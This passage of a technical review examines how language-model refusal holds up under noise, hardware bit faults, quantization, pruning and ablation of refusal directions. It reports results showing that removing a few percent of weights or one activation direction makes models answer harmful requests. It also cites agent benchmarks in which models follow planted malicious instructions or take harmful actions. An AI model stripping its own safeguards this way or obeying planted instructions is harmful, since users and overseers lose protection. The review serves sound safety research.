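where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original weights, and the change moves the center of the cloud. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so their average scores cannot differ much. The argument makes no assumption about the direction of the change, and so it covers even the most harmful one.

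With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the bound guarantees a safety score of at least 83% after a move of 0.001, 61% after 0.003 and 24% after 0.006. Chen and colleagues put the edge of the guaranteed region at 0.01, where the bound guarantees only 2%.

Real fine-tuning moves the weights much farther. The shortest distance Chen and colleagues measured was 0.071, for training on AdvBench with a very low learning rate. Training on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, moved the weights by 0.25 or 3.1 depending on the learning rate, and the distance to an official version of the model for long documents was 152. The bound guarantees practically nothing at any of these distances, so the theorem cannot rule out that refusal fails there, though refusal may still hold.

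Total distance alone is a poor test of whether a fine-tuned model has left the basin. Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside it because the noise moves the weights much farther in total, by about 0.003 × √(7 billion) ≈ 251. But that noise is spread over seven billion dimensions, and it typically moves the weights only about 0.003 along any one chosen direction. Fine-tuning that moves them 0.071 along a single harmful direction goes about 24 times as far that way. When Chen and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-7B in the direction of training on harmful data, refusal collapsed quickly while the other abilities stayed intact.

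The guarantee also covers only the average over noisy copies, not the single model that a customer would normally run. To use the guarantee, an operator would have to add fresh noise to the fine-tuned weights before running the model, and accept any resulting loss in quality.

### Accidental bit faults

Hardware faults are also random, but they can change a few weights by a lot instead of all weights by a little. A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, and radiation, low voltage or aging parts can flip a bit. The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight changes it by at most about 0.1%, but flipping the top bit of the exponent can turn 0.01 into 655. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) found that flips in low-order bits were almost harmless and that the highest-order bits were the most sensitive.

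Typical fault rates differ between environments by up to seven orders of magnitude. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, list about 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ errors per bit for data-center memory with error correction, 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ for on-chip memory, and up to 10⁻⁵ for systems exposed to radiation. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits. It would have about a 10% chance of containing a flipped bit at a rate of 10⁻¹², about 1,100 flipped bits at 10⁻⁸, and more than a million at 10⁻⁵.

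The same kind of damage can look gradual on one task and sudden on another. Wen and colleagues injected faults at rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ and sorted the wrong answers by type. On mathematics problems, the errors worsened in stages. At low rates the models mostly made mistakes in reasoning, at higher rates some replies changed language or broke off early, and at the highest rates most were meaningless strings. On coding problems, the mix of error types hardly changed up to a rate of 10⁻⁹, but above that every corrupted answer was a meaningless string.

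A single flipped bit usually has little effect on a model's accuracy. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one random bit per trial in three models with four to nine billion weights, and average accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points on any of 13 tasks. They attribute this partly to self-correction, because later layers reduced the effect of errors in earlier ones and accuracy fell most when the fault was in the last three or four layers.

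A fault's effect also depends on when it occurs. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a fault in the activations lowered average accuracy from 42.4% to 38.5% if it occurred while the models computed the first token of the answer, but only to 42.0% if it occurred at a later token. Huang and colleagues did not test refusal, but it may be similarly sensitive to faults at the first token, since the opening tokens largely determine whether a model refuses.

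The closest evidence on safety comes from tests of LLM agents. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models with 27 to 30 billion weights on 218 tasks. It repeated each task many times, for 6,814 runs in total, about two thirds of them with a fault. Each fault flipped two bits of one randomly chosen weight, because common error-correcting memory repairs single flips but not double ones. The fault stayed in place for the whole run.

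One of their benchmarks, AgentDojo, hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads and measures how often the agent follows them. Another, Agentic Misalignment, measures how often an agent takes a harmful action when a scenario gives it the chance.

| Model | Followed malicious instructions, without and with faults | Took harmful action, without and with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7%, 32.5% | 33.3%, 42.2% |
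| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6%, 3.0% | 5.6%, 3.4% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 51.3%, 49.7% | 5.6%, 4.5% |

The AgentDojo figures include only pairs of runs in which the agent completed its task both with and without the fault, so that a run does not count as safe just because the agent failed its task. On average, the faults made almost no difference to the rate of harmful actions, which rose in Qwen3.6-27B and fell slightly in the other two models. Rubey and colleagues say that separating the effect of faults from ordinary variation between runs will take more rigorous statistics, so the increase is only suggestive.

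They also took a fault in two bits that had led Qwen3.6-27B to follow a malicious instruction, and ran the same damaged model on all the AgentDojo tasks. The rate at which it followed malicious instructions rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% on tasks set in the workplace chat program Slack. Its success at the assigned tasks barely changed, going from 56% to 58%. Because they chose this fault for its bad result, the experiment shows that such faults exist but not how common they are.

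### Rare single points of failure

An average over faults can easily hide a fault like this. If one fault in a hundred raised the rate by 12 points and the rest left it unchanged, the average would rise by 0.12 points, far less than the differences in the table.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, measured the same kind of rare failure in a model's general ability. In each of 500 trials, they randomly flipped bits in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, with a probability of 3 in 10,000 per bit. Most of the damaged models predicted text about as well as before, but 26 (5.2%) failed catastrophically, which Liu and Chen defined as a perplexity above 100. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and in the worst case it reached 6,442. In four larger models, with 1,000 trials each, the failure rate was between 0.1% and 3.4%.

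Every trial flipped a very large number of bits, but when Liu and Chen examined some of the failed trials, they found individual bits that caused a collapse on their own. The weights containing these bits all multiplied the same input channel, whose activation reached about 6 while most others stayed within 0.2 of zero. An error in a weight changes the output by the error times the activation, so the same flip changes the output about 30 times as much when the activation is 6 as when it is 0.2.

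If each failure were caused by a fault in a single critical bit, a failure rate of 5.2% would imply that roughly 180 of the model's hundreds of millions of bits are critical. The experiment's fault rate was at least 30 times higher than even the rates listed for radiation-exposed hardware, so catastrophic failures should be far rarer in normal use.

These bits explain why hardware faults behave so differently from Gaussian noise. Noise on every weight has billions of small effects that mostly average out, so Chen and colleagues found nearly the same curve in different random directions. A bit fault can cause a large error in a single weight, with no other errors to cancel it.

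Liu and Chen measured how well models predict ordinary text, so their catastrophic cases are broken models, which an operator would probably notice. But the problem with averages also applies to refusal. Suppose 500 copies of a model each have a refusal rate of 98%, and damage makes 26 of them stop refusing altogether but leaves the rest unaffected. The average refusal rate is then 93%, the same as if every copy had lost five points. A damage curve made of such averages would look like a mild, gradual decline, although no copy had declined gradually.

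A small number of trials may miss the failures entirely. At a failure rate of 5.2%, three trials have an 85% chance of showing none, and 20 trials have a 34% chance. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a researcher needs 57 trials at that rate and about 3,000 at a rate of 0.1%.

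## Quantization and pruning used to shrink models

Compression changes a model's weights deliberately, and applying the same method to the same weights usually produces identical copies. Unlike with hardware faults, operators therefore don't have to search for a rare copy that fails. They still have to test the exact version that users will get, because two methods that store the same number of bits can affect refusal very differently.

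### How large a dose one bit is

To round a group of numbers to b bits, a simple quantizer places 2^b evenly spaced values between the smallest number and the largest, and replaces each number with the nearest of these values. The gap between neighboring values is

step = (largest − smallest) / (2^b − 1)

Removing one bit slightly more than doubles the quantization step. The step grows by a factor of 15/7 (about 2.14) from four bits to three, and by 7/3 (about 2.33) from three bits to two. Going from eight bits to four makes the step 17 times as large.

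If the rounding error is equally likely to fall anywhere within a step, its standard deviation is the step divided by √12. Rounding error can then be roughly compared with random weight noise. The last column of the table assumes that the weights in a group average zero and span six of their standard deviations.

| Bits | Available values | Step, as a share of the range | Typical error, as a share of the weights' overall size |
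|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 64 | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 32 | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 16 | 6.7% | 12% |
| 3 | 8 | 14% | 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 33% | 58% |

By this estimate, four-bit rounding changes the weights about as much as noise at a dose of 0.12 on the scale used by Peng and colleagues, and two-bit rounding exceeds the largest dose they tried, 0.5. Real quantizers should do somewhat better, because many choose their roundings to preserve each layer's output. Still, going from three bits to two more than doubles the dose, so a drop in refusal between them looks more sudden when plotted against bits than it is.

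### Rounding the key-value cache

Xu and colleagues rounded only the key-value cache, which can take up most of a system's memory in long conversations, and left the weights unchanged. They tested eleven open-weight models, with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, on five benchmarks containing 1,894 requests in total. The WildGuard classifier sorted the replies into refusals and answers. The table gives flip rates for seven of the models on AdvBench's 520 harmful requests.

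| Model | Refusal rate before | Flip rate, 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0% | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7% | 3.2% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
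| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

The models began to fail at different bit-widths: Qwen-2.5-7B at six bits, Mistral-7B at four and Gemma-2-9B only at two. On a smaller set of plainly harmful requests, Qwen lost none of its 18 refusals at eight bits, 5 at six bits and 15 at five bits.

Gemma's flip rate rose from 0.8% to 91.8% when its cache lost one bit of precision, which is a sharp collapse by either measure of dose. The damage-curve formula gives a steepness of about 8.5 if the dose is the rounding step and about 18 if it is the measured error in the cache. The measured error grew by a factor of only 1.5, less than the simple error formula predicts, because that formula is inaccurate when so few values are left.

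Xu and colleagues stress that operators who monitor only perplexity can miss the loss of refusal. In their main example, quantizing Mistral-7B to four bits raised perplexity by only 3%, but the model stopped refusing 15.2% of the requests it had originally refused. Its overall refusal rate hardly changed, falling from 63.1% to 61.9%, because it stopped refusing about 50 requests and started refusing about 44 others. The rounding mostly changed which requests the model refused, as zero-mean noise should when many requests lie close to the boundary between refusing and complying.

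The same reshuffling occurs with social bias. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 50 quantized models with their originals. Up to 21% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. Answers the original model was uncertain about flipped 3 to 11 times as often as the rest.

Yi-1.5-9B is a better example of a drop in refusals that hardly shows up in perplexity. When the model was quantized to three bits, its refusal rate fell from 91.9% to 74.6%, while its perplexity rose by about a quarter.

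In the most severe collapses, the models also lost fluency. Perplexity rose 277-fold in Qwen-2.5-7B at six bits and 335-fold in Gemma at two bits. Qwen's success at following formatting instructions fell from 69.5% to 16.8% at six bits. These look like failures of the whole model rather than of refusal alone. Llama-3.1-8B kept refusing after it lost fluency. At three bits, its perplexity was almost five times the original, but only 1.7% of its refusals had flipped.

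An automatic judge may mislabel the garbled text that such models write. To check this, two people labeled 200 replies without knowing which model wrote them, and counted garbled text as refusal. The flip rates barely changed, with 92.0% for Gemma at two bits and 90.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B at four bits. This makes it less likely that garbled text explains the collapse, and more likely that severe rounding lowers refusal margins.

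However, WildGuard labeled 97% of the four-bit Qwen's replies to harmless but dangerous-sounding requests as refusals, compared with 10% of its replies to the harmful requests in AdvBench. A working model is unlikely to refuse harmless requests far more often than harmful ones, so at least some labels for badly damaged models are probably wrong.

Formats with the same number of bits can also differ in how many refusals they flip. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM, a program that companies use to serve models, with the cache in an 8-bit floating-point format. Of the model's 99 refusals on a sample of 100 requests, 30.3% flipped. With a more precise 8-bit floating-point format, 7.1% flipped, and in a simulation with evenly spaced 8-bit values, only 0.2% did.

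The formats space their 256 values differently. Between 64 and 128, the floating-point format with the 30.3% flip rate can store only 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128. The other floating-point format has a value every 8 units in that range, and an even grid from −128 to 128 has a value about every unit. Floating-point formats have much finer spacing near zero, but this does not help if the activations that matter for refusal are large.

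### Why models collapse at different points

Xu and colleagues explain these differences by where a model carries refusal in its activations. Perplexity depends on the activations as a whole, but refusal may depend on a few directions in them. Suppose the refusal signal has, per dimension, a fraction α of the average squared size of the activations. If rounding adds equal noise to every dimension, the signal-to-noise ratio for refusal is

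SNR for refusal = α × SNR overall

With an overall signal-to-noise ratio of 100 and α = 0.01, the refusal signal is only as strong as the noise, although the activations as a whole are still clear. Xu and colleagues suggest that α lies between 0.001 and 0.01, but they assume this range in their derivation because it would explain the gap between perplexity and refusal.

Channels with unusually large ranges, called outlier channels, increase the step size for every channel that shares their scale. Suppose the widest channel in a layer has a range of 100, and a channel that matters for refusal has a range of 5. At four bits with a shared scale, the step is 100/15, or 6.7, so the smaller channel's whole range fits within one step and its information is mostly lost. With its own scale, that channel would have a step of 0.33. But if the refusal channel had a range of 90, giving it its own scale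 would reduce the step only from 6.7 to 6.

To find out which case applies, Xu and colleagues first rounded one layer at a time to three bits and took the layer with the most flips. They then compared the flip rate there under a shared scale with the rate when each channel had its own scale. They call the result per-channel reduction:

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with separate scales / flip rate with a shared scale)

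A PCR near 100% means that outliers elsewhere reduced the precision of the refusal channels, and that separate scales restore it. A low PCR means that refusal relies on the outlier channels themselves. The PCR was 100% for Gemma, 77% for Mistral-7B and 55% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

Some quantizers rotate the activations before rounding, which spreads large values over all the channels. Based on the measure, rotation should help a model whose refusal channels suffer from outliers and may hurt one whose refusal depends on those outliers. At two bits, rotation cut Gemma's flip rate from 91.7% to zero but raised Qwen-2.5-7B's from 80.2% to 92.4%. The Qwen result is weaker evidence because the model's text was already badly broken at two bits.

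PCR describes one layer, so Xu and colleagues also measured layer spread, the number of layers where rounding that layer alone flipped more than 10% of refusals. It was 33 of 48 layers in Yi-1.5-9B, 19 of 32 in Mixtral, 12 of 32 in Mistral-7B and none in Gemma. In Qwen-2.5-7B, rounding only the first layer flipped 69% of refusals. When many layers contribute to the damage, restoring precision in one of them may not be enough.

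These layer tests used one scale for a whole layer, which is harsher than the rounding used for the flip rates in the table, where each token had its own scale. When Xu and colleagues rounded just Mistral's first four layers to three bits with one scale per layer, 31 of 38 refusals flipped, compared with ten when they rounded all 32 layers to three bits with one scale per token.

### Whether distributed refusal fails more gradually

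Xu and colleagues suggest that refusal fails more gradually when many layers contribute to it, and the flip rates give this some support. With the rounding step as the dose, the steepness between three bits and two is about 3.5 for both Yi-1.5-9B and Mistral-7B, whose refusal depends on many layers. It is about 5.5 for Mixtral, 8.5 for Gemma and 10 for Qwen-2.5-72B, where one layer alone flipped 52% of refusals.

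However, Xu and colleagues class Gemma as concentrated even though its most sensitive layer flipped only 5.4% of refusals, while they class Mistral-Small-24B as diffuse even though its most sensitive layer flipped a higher share, 8.3%. If Gemma were classed as diffuse, the pattern would be much weaker.

A model that fails gradually can still lose more of its refusals than one that fails more suddenly. Mistral-7B fails more gradually than Gemma but starts earlier. At four bits, Mistral had lost 15.2% of its refusals and Gemma 0.2%. At three bits, Mistral had lost 17.1% and Gemma 0.8%. Mistral did better only at two bits, where both models had lost most of their refusals.

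Weak refusal in the original models may explain the gradual curves more simply than the number of layers does. Mistral-7B and Mixtral originally refused only 63% and 73% of AdvBench's requests, so many of their refusals probably had small margins and would flip early under any damage. Of the four models that originally refused at least 98%, only Qwen-2.5-7B lost more than 0.2% of its refusals at four bits.

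Testing one model on two benchmarks separates these explanations, because the model's layers stay the same. Before quantization, Qwen-2.5-72B refused 67% of the requests in HarmBench and 99% of those in AdvBench. Its flip rates on HarmBench were 1.4% at four bits, 14.5% at three and 91.6% at two. The steepness between three bits and two was about 5 on HarmBench, compared with about 10 on AdvBench. Changing the requests therefore affected the shape of the curve about as much as most of the differences between models did, as the margin argument predicts.

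### Rounding the weights

Rounding the weights to four bits usually does less harm than these cache results might suggest. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models from six families at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six temperatures, which control how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies from 161 configurations. Four-bit weights kept the attack success rate (ASR) the same or lowered it in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model before compression, whose ASR rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

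Temperature had a larger effect on the consistency of refusals. In vulnerable models, decision instability reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1.0, even when average ASR changed only modestly. Quantization and temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects.

This affects how to interpret flip rates, because some requests flip without any damage. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured a flip rate of 5.1% at temperature zero and 23.6% at 1.0 for an undamaged Llama-3.1-8B. A flip rate of a few percent after compression may therefore be ordinary variation between runs. The cache study partly guards against this, since repeated runs with three random seeds gave identical results.

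Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, reach a gloomier conclusion than Prasad and Pal. They compressed six models of the size that might run on a phone or workstation and gave each 100 harmful requests. They report total flips and lost refusals, and the difference between the two is the number of new refusals. (This assumes that both figures are shares of all 100 requests, as their whole-number percentages suggest.)

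| Model | 8-bit weights: refusals lost, gained | 4-bit weights | Smallest 10% of weights removed | Smallest 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2, 10 | 5, 16 | 9, 11 | 14, 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1, 1 | 4, 1 | 0, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 8, 4 | 10, 12 | 9, 9 | 10, 12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1, 3 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 7, 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1, 4 | 2, 4 | 1, 3 | 4, 7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 6, 2 | 9, 9 | 7, 7 | 7, 5 |

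Li and colleagues conclude that compression systematically weakens refusal. But after quantization to four bits, only Gemma-2-2B refused fewer requests overall, and Llama-3.2-1B refused 11 more. Their data on overall refusal rates therefore agree with Prasad and Pal. Their scoring is crude because it counts any reply containing a word such as "illegal" or "harmful" as a refusal, even if the word is part of a warning before a full answer.

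Other evidence is harder to reconcile. According to Xu and colleagues, *Q-resafe* (2025) found consistent safety losses across 66 quantized models. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models with at most about seven billion weights in several common storage formats, including two four-bit formats, AWQ and GPTQ. In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while a measure of text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved.

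Refusal changed much more gradually with GGUF, a family of formats. For each format, the table shows the largest change in any model's refusal, up or down, as scored by a judge model.

| Format | Nominal bits | Largest change in refusal rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 8 | 2.6 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 5 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 4 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 3 | 8.2 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 2 | 16.4 |
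| AWQ | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 51.4 |

Model size explains part of the contrast between these four-bit formats, but bit-width cannot. The largest losses were in models with one to three billion weights, and SmolLM3-3B, which had the worst result in Prasad and Pal's study, is about as small. But while Llama-3.2-1B lost 62 points of refusal in Kadadekar's tests when quantized with AWQ, it gained 11 points in a different four-bit format in tests by Li and colleagues. Small models apparently do not fail in every four-bit format.

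AWQ is not reliably harmful either, since Prasad and Pal used it for their four-bit models. Some of Kadadekar's losses may come from the software. He ran the GGUF versions in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ versions in others, but compared all versions of a model with a single baseline. The programs may have presented requests to the model differently. The AWQ version of Llama-3.2-1B also gained eight points on text quality, and rounding alone is unlikely to improve a model that much.

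Scoring adds further uncertainty. Kadadekar found gaps of up to 65 points between a phrase-matching scorer and a judge model on the same replies. A stronger judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, confirmed all the serious losses, so the choice of judge does not explain them. However, the stronger judge could not correct for a difference in software.

Kadadekar also looked for the cause inside the models. Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this did not predict which models would lose refusals. The refusal direction, a direction in the activations along which refused and answered requests differ, did not predict it either. It stayed almost the same in every quantized model, with a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means identical. The models could still have lost margin, because activations can move along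 a direction that has not changed.

The wording of refusals was more informative. Models that came to refuse less often also tended to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways. Because the opening of a reply largely determines the rest, this variation may be a useful warning sign, though Kadadekar tested it only on the models he used to develop it.

### Removing the smallest weights

Magnitude pruning sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, whatever their role in the model, unlike pruning aimed at safety-critical neurons. Li and colleagues removed the smallest 10% and then 20% of the weights in their six models. They report that pruning has threshold effects, whereas quantization error builds up smoothly. For example, when the share of removed weights went from 10% to 20%, lost refusals rose from one to four in 100 in Llama-3.1-8B and from two to seven in Qwen-2.5-7B.

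These data cannot show a threshold. They cover only two levels of pruning. A proportional increase would have given two and four lost refusals instead of four and seven, but a difference of two or three requests in 100 could easily be chance. Mistral-7B lost seven refusals at both levels, and Phi-3.5-mini went from nine to ten.

The share of weights removed is also a misleading measure of damage. Pruning removes the smallest weights first, so removing the second tenth changes the model more than removing the first. If the weights follow a normal distribution, removing the smallest 10% changes them by about 2.3% of their overall size, and removing 20% changes them by about 6.5%, nearly three times as much. Both changes are small, below the estimate for four-bit rounding, and a real collapse might appear only at much higher levels of pruning.

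*SafeStart* (2026) tests a different way of leaving out parts of a model. Mixture-of-experts models divide the neurons in a layer into groups, called experts, and use only some of them for each token. Operators can save computation by using fewer. In one set of tests, the attack success rate (ASR) measured with Llama Guard 3 was 5.5% originally, 1.9% with six active experts and 53.2% with two. ASR fell by 3.8 points with two experts when measured with the HarmBench classifier, so the sudden rise appears with only one of the two classifiers. The damaged model may have stopped refusing harmful requests without giving answers that were of much use.

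The judges agreed more closely in another set of tests, where reducing the active experts from four to three raised ASR from 37% to 51% as measured by Llama Guard. ASR with three experts was higher than the original model's by 13.8 points under Llama Guard and 12.7 under the HarmBench classifier. *SafeStart* also retested an undamaged model with the requests in a different order, and nine requests flipped one way and 12 the other. When the same model used five experts instead of six, 13 flipped one way and 18 the other, so ordinary variation may explain many of the flips seen with five experts.

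### When mild compression raises refusal

The fall in ASR with six active experts is one of several cases in which mild compression made a model refuse more. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work with the same finding for quantized weights. In the cache study, rounding to three bits raised the HarmBench refusal rate from 65% to 77% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63% to 78% in Mistral-Small-24B.

The extra refusals do not necessarily make a model safer. At three bits, Llama also refused 30% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 8%, and Mistral-Small refused 22%, up from 12%. Both models had become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. At two bits, Llama refused 85% of the harmless requests but no longer refused 58% of the AdvBench requests it had refused before.

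A damage curve can therefore rise before it falls, which the standard formula does not allow for. An operator who tests only a mildly compressed copy may see refusal improve and conclude that the model can be compressed further. Testing harmless requests as well would reveal the problem earlier.

### Compression that protects refusal

Compression can keep more of a model's refusals at the same nominal bit-width. Xu and colleagues gave each group of 64 channels in Gemma's cache its own scale, which reduced the flip rate at two bits from 91.8% to 2.7% and used about 3% more cache memory. They kept the first two layers of Qwen-2.5-7B at full precision, which cut its flip rate at four bits from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more memory. Mistral-7B, which has a wide layer spread, benefited less. Separate scales for groups of channels lowered its flip rate at four bits from 15.2% to 7.3%.

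They also tried KIVI, an existing method that gives each channel of the keys its own scale. Under KIVI, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 13.8% of its refusals at four bits and 62.1% at two, so it declined later and more gradually. Gemma lost only 2.9% at two bits, so any collapse now lies outside the tested range. PCR predicted the size of these gains only roughly. DeepSeek-7B has a high PCR of 87.5%, but KIVI prevented only 22% of its flips at two bits, the same share as in Qwen-2.5-7B.

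For quantized weights, *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) includes safety in the objective that the quantizer optimizes, and *Q-resafe* repairs the model after quantization. Protecting more of the model does not always help. In Qwen-2.5-7B, keeping the first four layers of the cache at full precision preserved fewer refusals than keeping only the first two, apparently because errors arise where full-precision and rounded layers meet.

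## Removing the components that carry refusal

Ablation experiments, also called lesion experiments after the study of brain injuries, remove specific parts of a model, whereas compression alters weights regardless of their role in refusal. Ablation tests functional redundancy directly, because a model with a working spare pathway should keep refusing after it loses any one part. A result is harder to interpret when refusal survives than when it disappears, because the researchers may have removed the wrong part.

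### Removing a few percent of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched two Llama-2 chat models for weights that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for following ordinary instructions. They called these "safety-critical neurons", although each is a single weight rather than a computing unit. When they removed fewer than 3% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model, its attack success rate on 100 AdvBench requests rose from zero to over 90%. Its average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before.

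Random guessing would score about 37.5% on average across the six tests, because three offer two possible answers and the other three usually offer four. A model whose accuracy falls from 58% to 50% has therefore lost nearly two fifths of its lead over guessing.

A second version of the experiment treats each grid of weights in the model as a sum of simple patterns, called ranks. The largest grids in the 7-billion-parameter model have 4,096 ranks, and removing fewer than 100 of them (about 2.5%) also greatly increased the ASR. In one case the ASR reached 71% in normal use, while accuracy stayed at 58%.

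The control experiments show that refusal and general ability overlap closely. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusal, including those that also mattered for ordinary instructions, the model stopped refusing, but its accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. Removing only the most important rank lowered accuracy to 38%. So the 3% of weights are only the part of the refusal mechanism that the model can lose without breaking down, and the rest is also used for other tasks.

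Removing weights at random did far more harm to general ability. Accuracy fell below 50% with only 10% of the weights removed, and refusal also weakened noticeably. Removing the weights least important for refusal left the model usable and made it refuse slightly more reliably.

Removing 3% of the weights is a substantial change. A random 3% would account for about 17% of the weights' overall size (the square root of 0.03), compared with an estimated 12% for the error from four-bit rounding. This comparison is rough because the selected weights may be larger or smaller than average. Still, the experiment shows that a moderate amount of targeted damage removes refusal, not that refusal depends on a tiny number of weights.

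*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) repeated this kind of lesion on four ordinary chat models. Three of them reached an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 85% while losing less than 8% in accuracy. The most resistant, Llama-3-8B, reached 88% with a 13% drop in accuracy. Both studies counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so some of the counted successes may have been useless text.

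### One refusal direction, then several

A layer's activations for one word form a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A refusal direction points from the activations for answered requests towards those for refused ones. Removing the direction erases only the part of the activations that lies along it.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal in many chat models. Removing the direction made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that removing the direction had little effect on most tests of ability. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores on it fell by 3 to 8 points in seven models.

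Wollschläger and colleagues used a different search method and found directions that also controlled refusal but caused about 40% less damage on TruthfulQA. Part of the lost truthfulness therefore came from the direction Arditi and colleagues used, which seems to have overlapped with something other than refusal.

They also found that more than one direction controls refusal. In every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that each controlled refusal. Mixtures of these directions also controlled it. Larger Qwen models seemed to support more such directions than smaller ones.

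Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the activations also became less aligned with the other in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter property, representational independence, which two directions have if removing either one leaves the activations just as closely aligned with the other in every layer examined. Several directions met this standard, and removing any one of them raised the ASR much more than removing a random direction did. The effect weakened with each further direction they found.

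The directions also differ with the reason for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared 11 categories, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions with missing information and tasks a model cannot do. The cosine similarity between the directions for two categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 0 means perpendicular. Directions related to safety and content policy resembled one another more than they resembled the rest.

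Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled more tightly for the wording of requests by writing 213 sets of four similar prompts. In each set, one prompt asked for something the model could not know, another asked for something it should not provide, and the other two were their harmless, answerable counterparts. In six models, the peak similarity between the directions for the two kinds of refusal ranged from 0.70 to 0.79.

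Son and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activations. A classifier trained on safety refusals was right about 80% to 86% of the time on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. They interpret this to mean that both kinds of refusal share an early step that commits the model to refusing, and that later layers specify the reason.

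Because of these similarities, damaging one direction will partly affect the others. If two directions have a cosine similarity of c, erasing one directly removes a share c² of a signal along the other, which is 25% for a similarity of 0.5 and 56% for 0.75. So the directions for different categories can be clearly distinct and still fail together to a considerable extent.

### Why several directions can leave no spare

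Coalson and Hong tested whether the extra directions protect refusal. They gave four ordinary models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench before and after erasing a single refusal direction throughout the network. The table gives the ASR for two versions of the direction, one found with the 2024 method and one with Wollschläger and colleagues' method.

| Model | ASR before | 2024 direction removed | 2025 direction removed |
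|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 66.5% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.5% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.5% | 60.0% | 44.0% |

Coalson and Hong call these models fail-open, a term from engineering. An electric lock that opens during a power cut is fail-open, and one that stays shut is fail-closed. A fail-open model complies when part of its refusal mechanism fails. They conclude that any redundancy among the refusal directions isn't functional.

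Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions whose removal makes the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, which helps explain the result. This search would miss a fully redundant direction, because the model would still refuse without it. A long list of refusal directions therefore shows which directions refusal needs, but is little evidence of how many it could do without.

Each additional part that a system needs makes it more likely to fail. If refusal needs all five pathways of the earlier example, instead of any one of them, and each fails with probability 0.2, refusal survives with probability 0.8^5, or 33%, compared with 80% for a single pathway.

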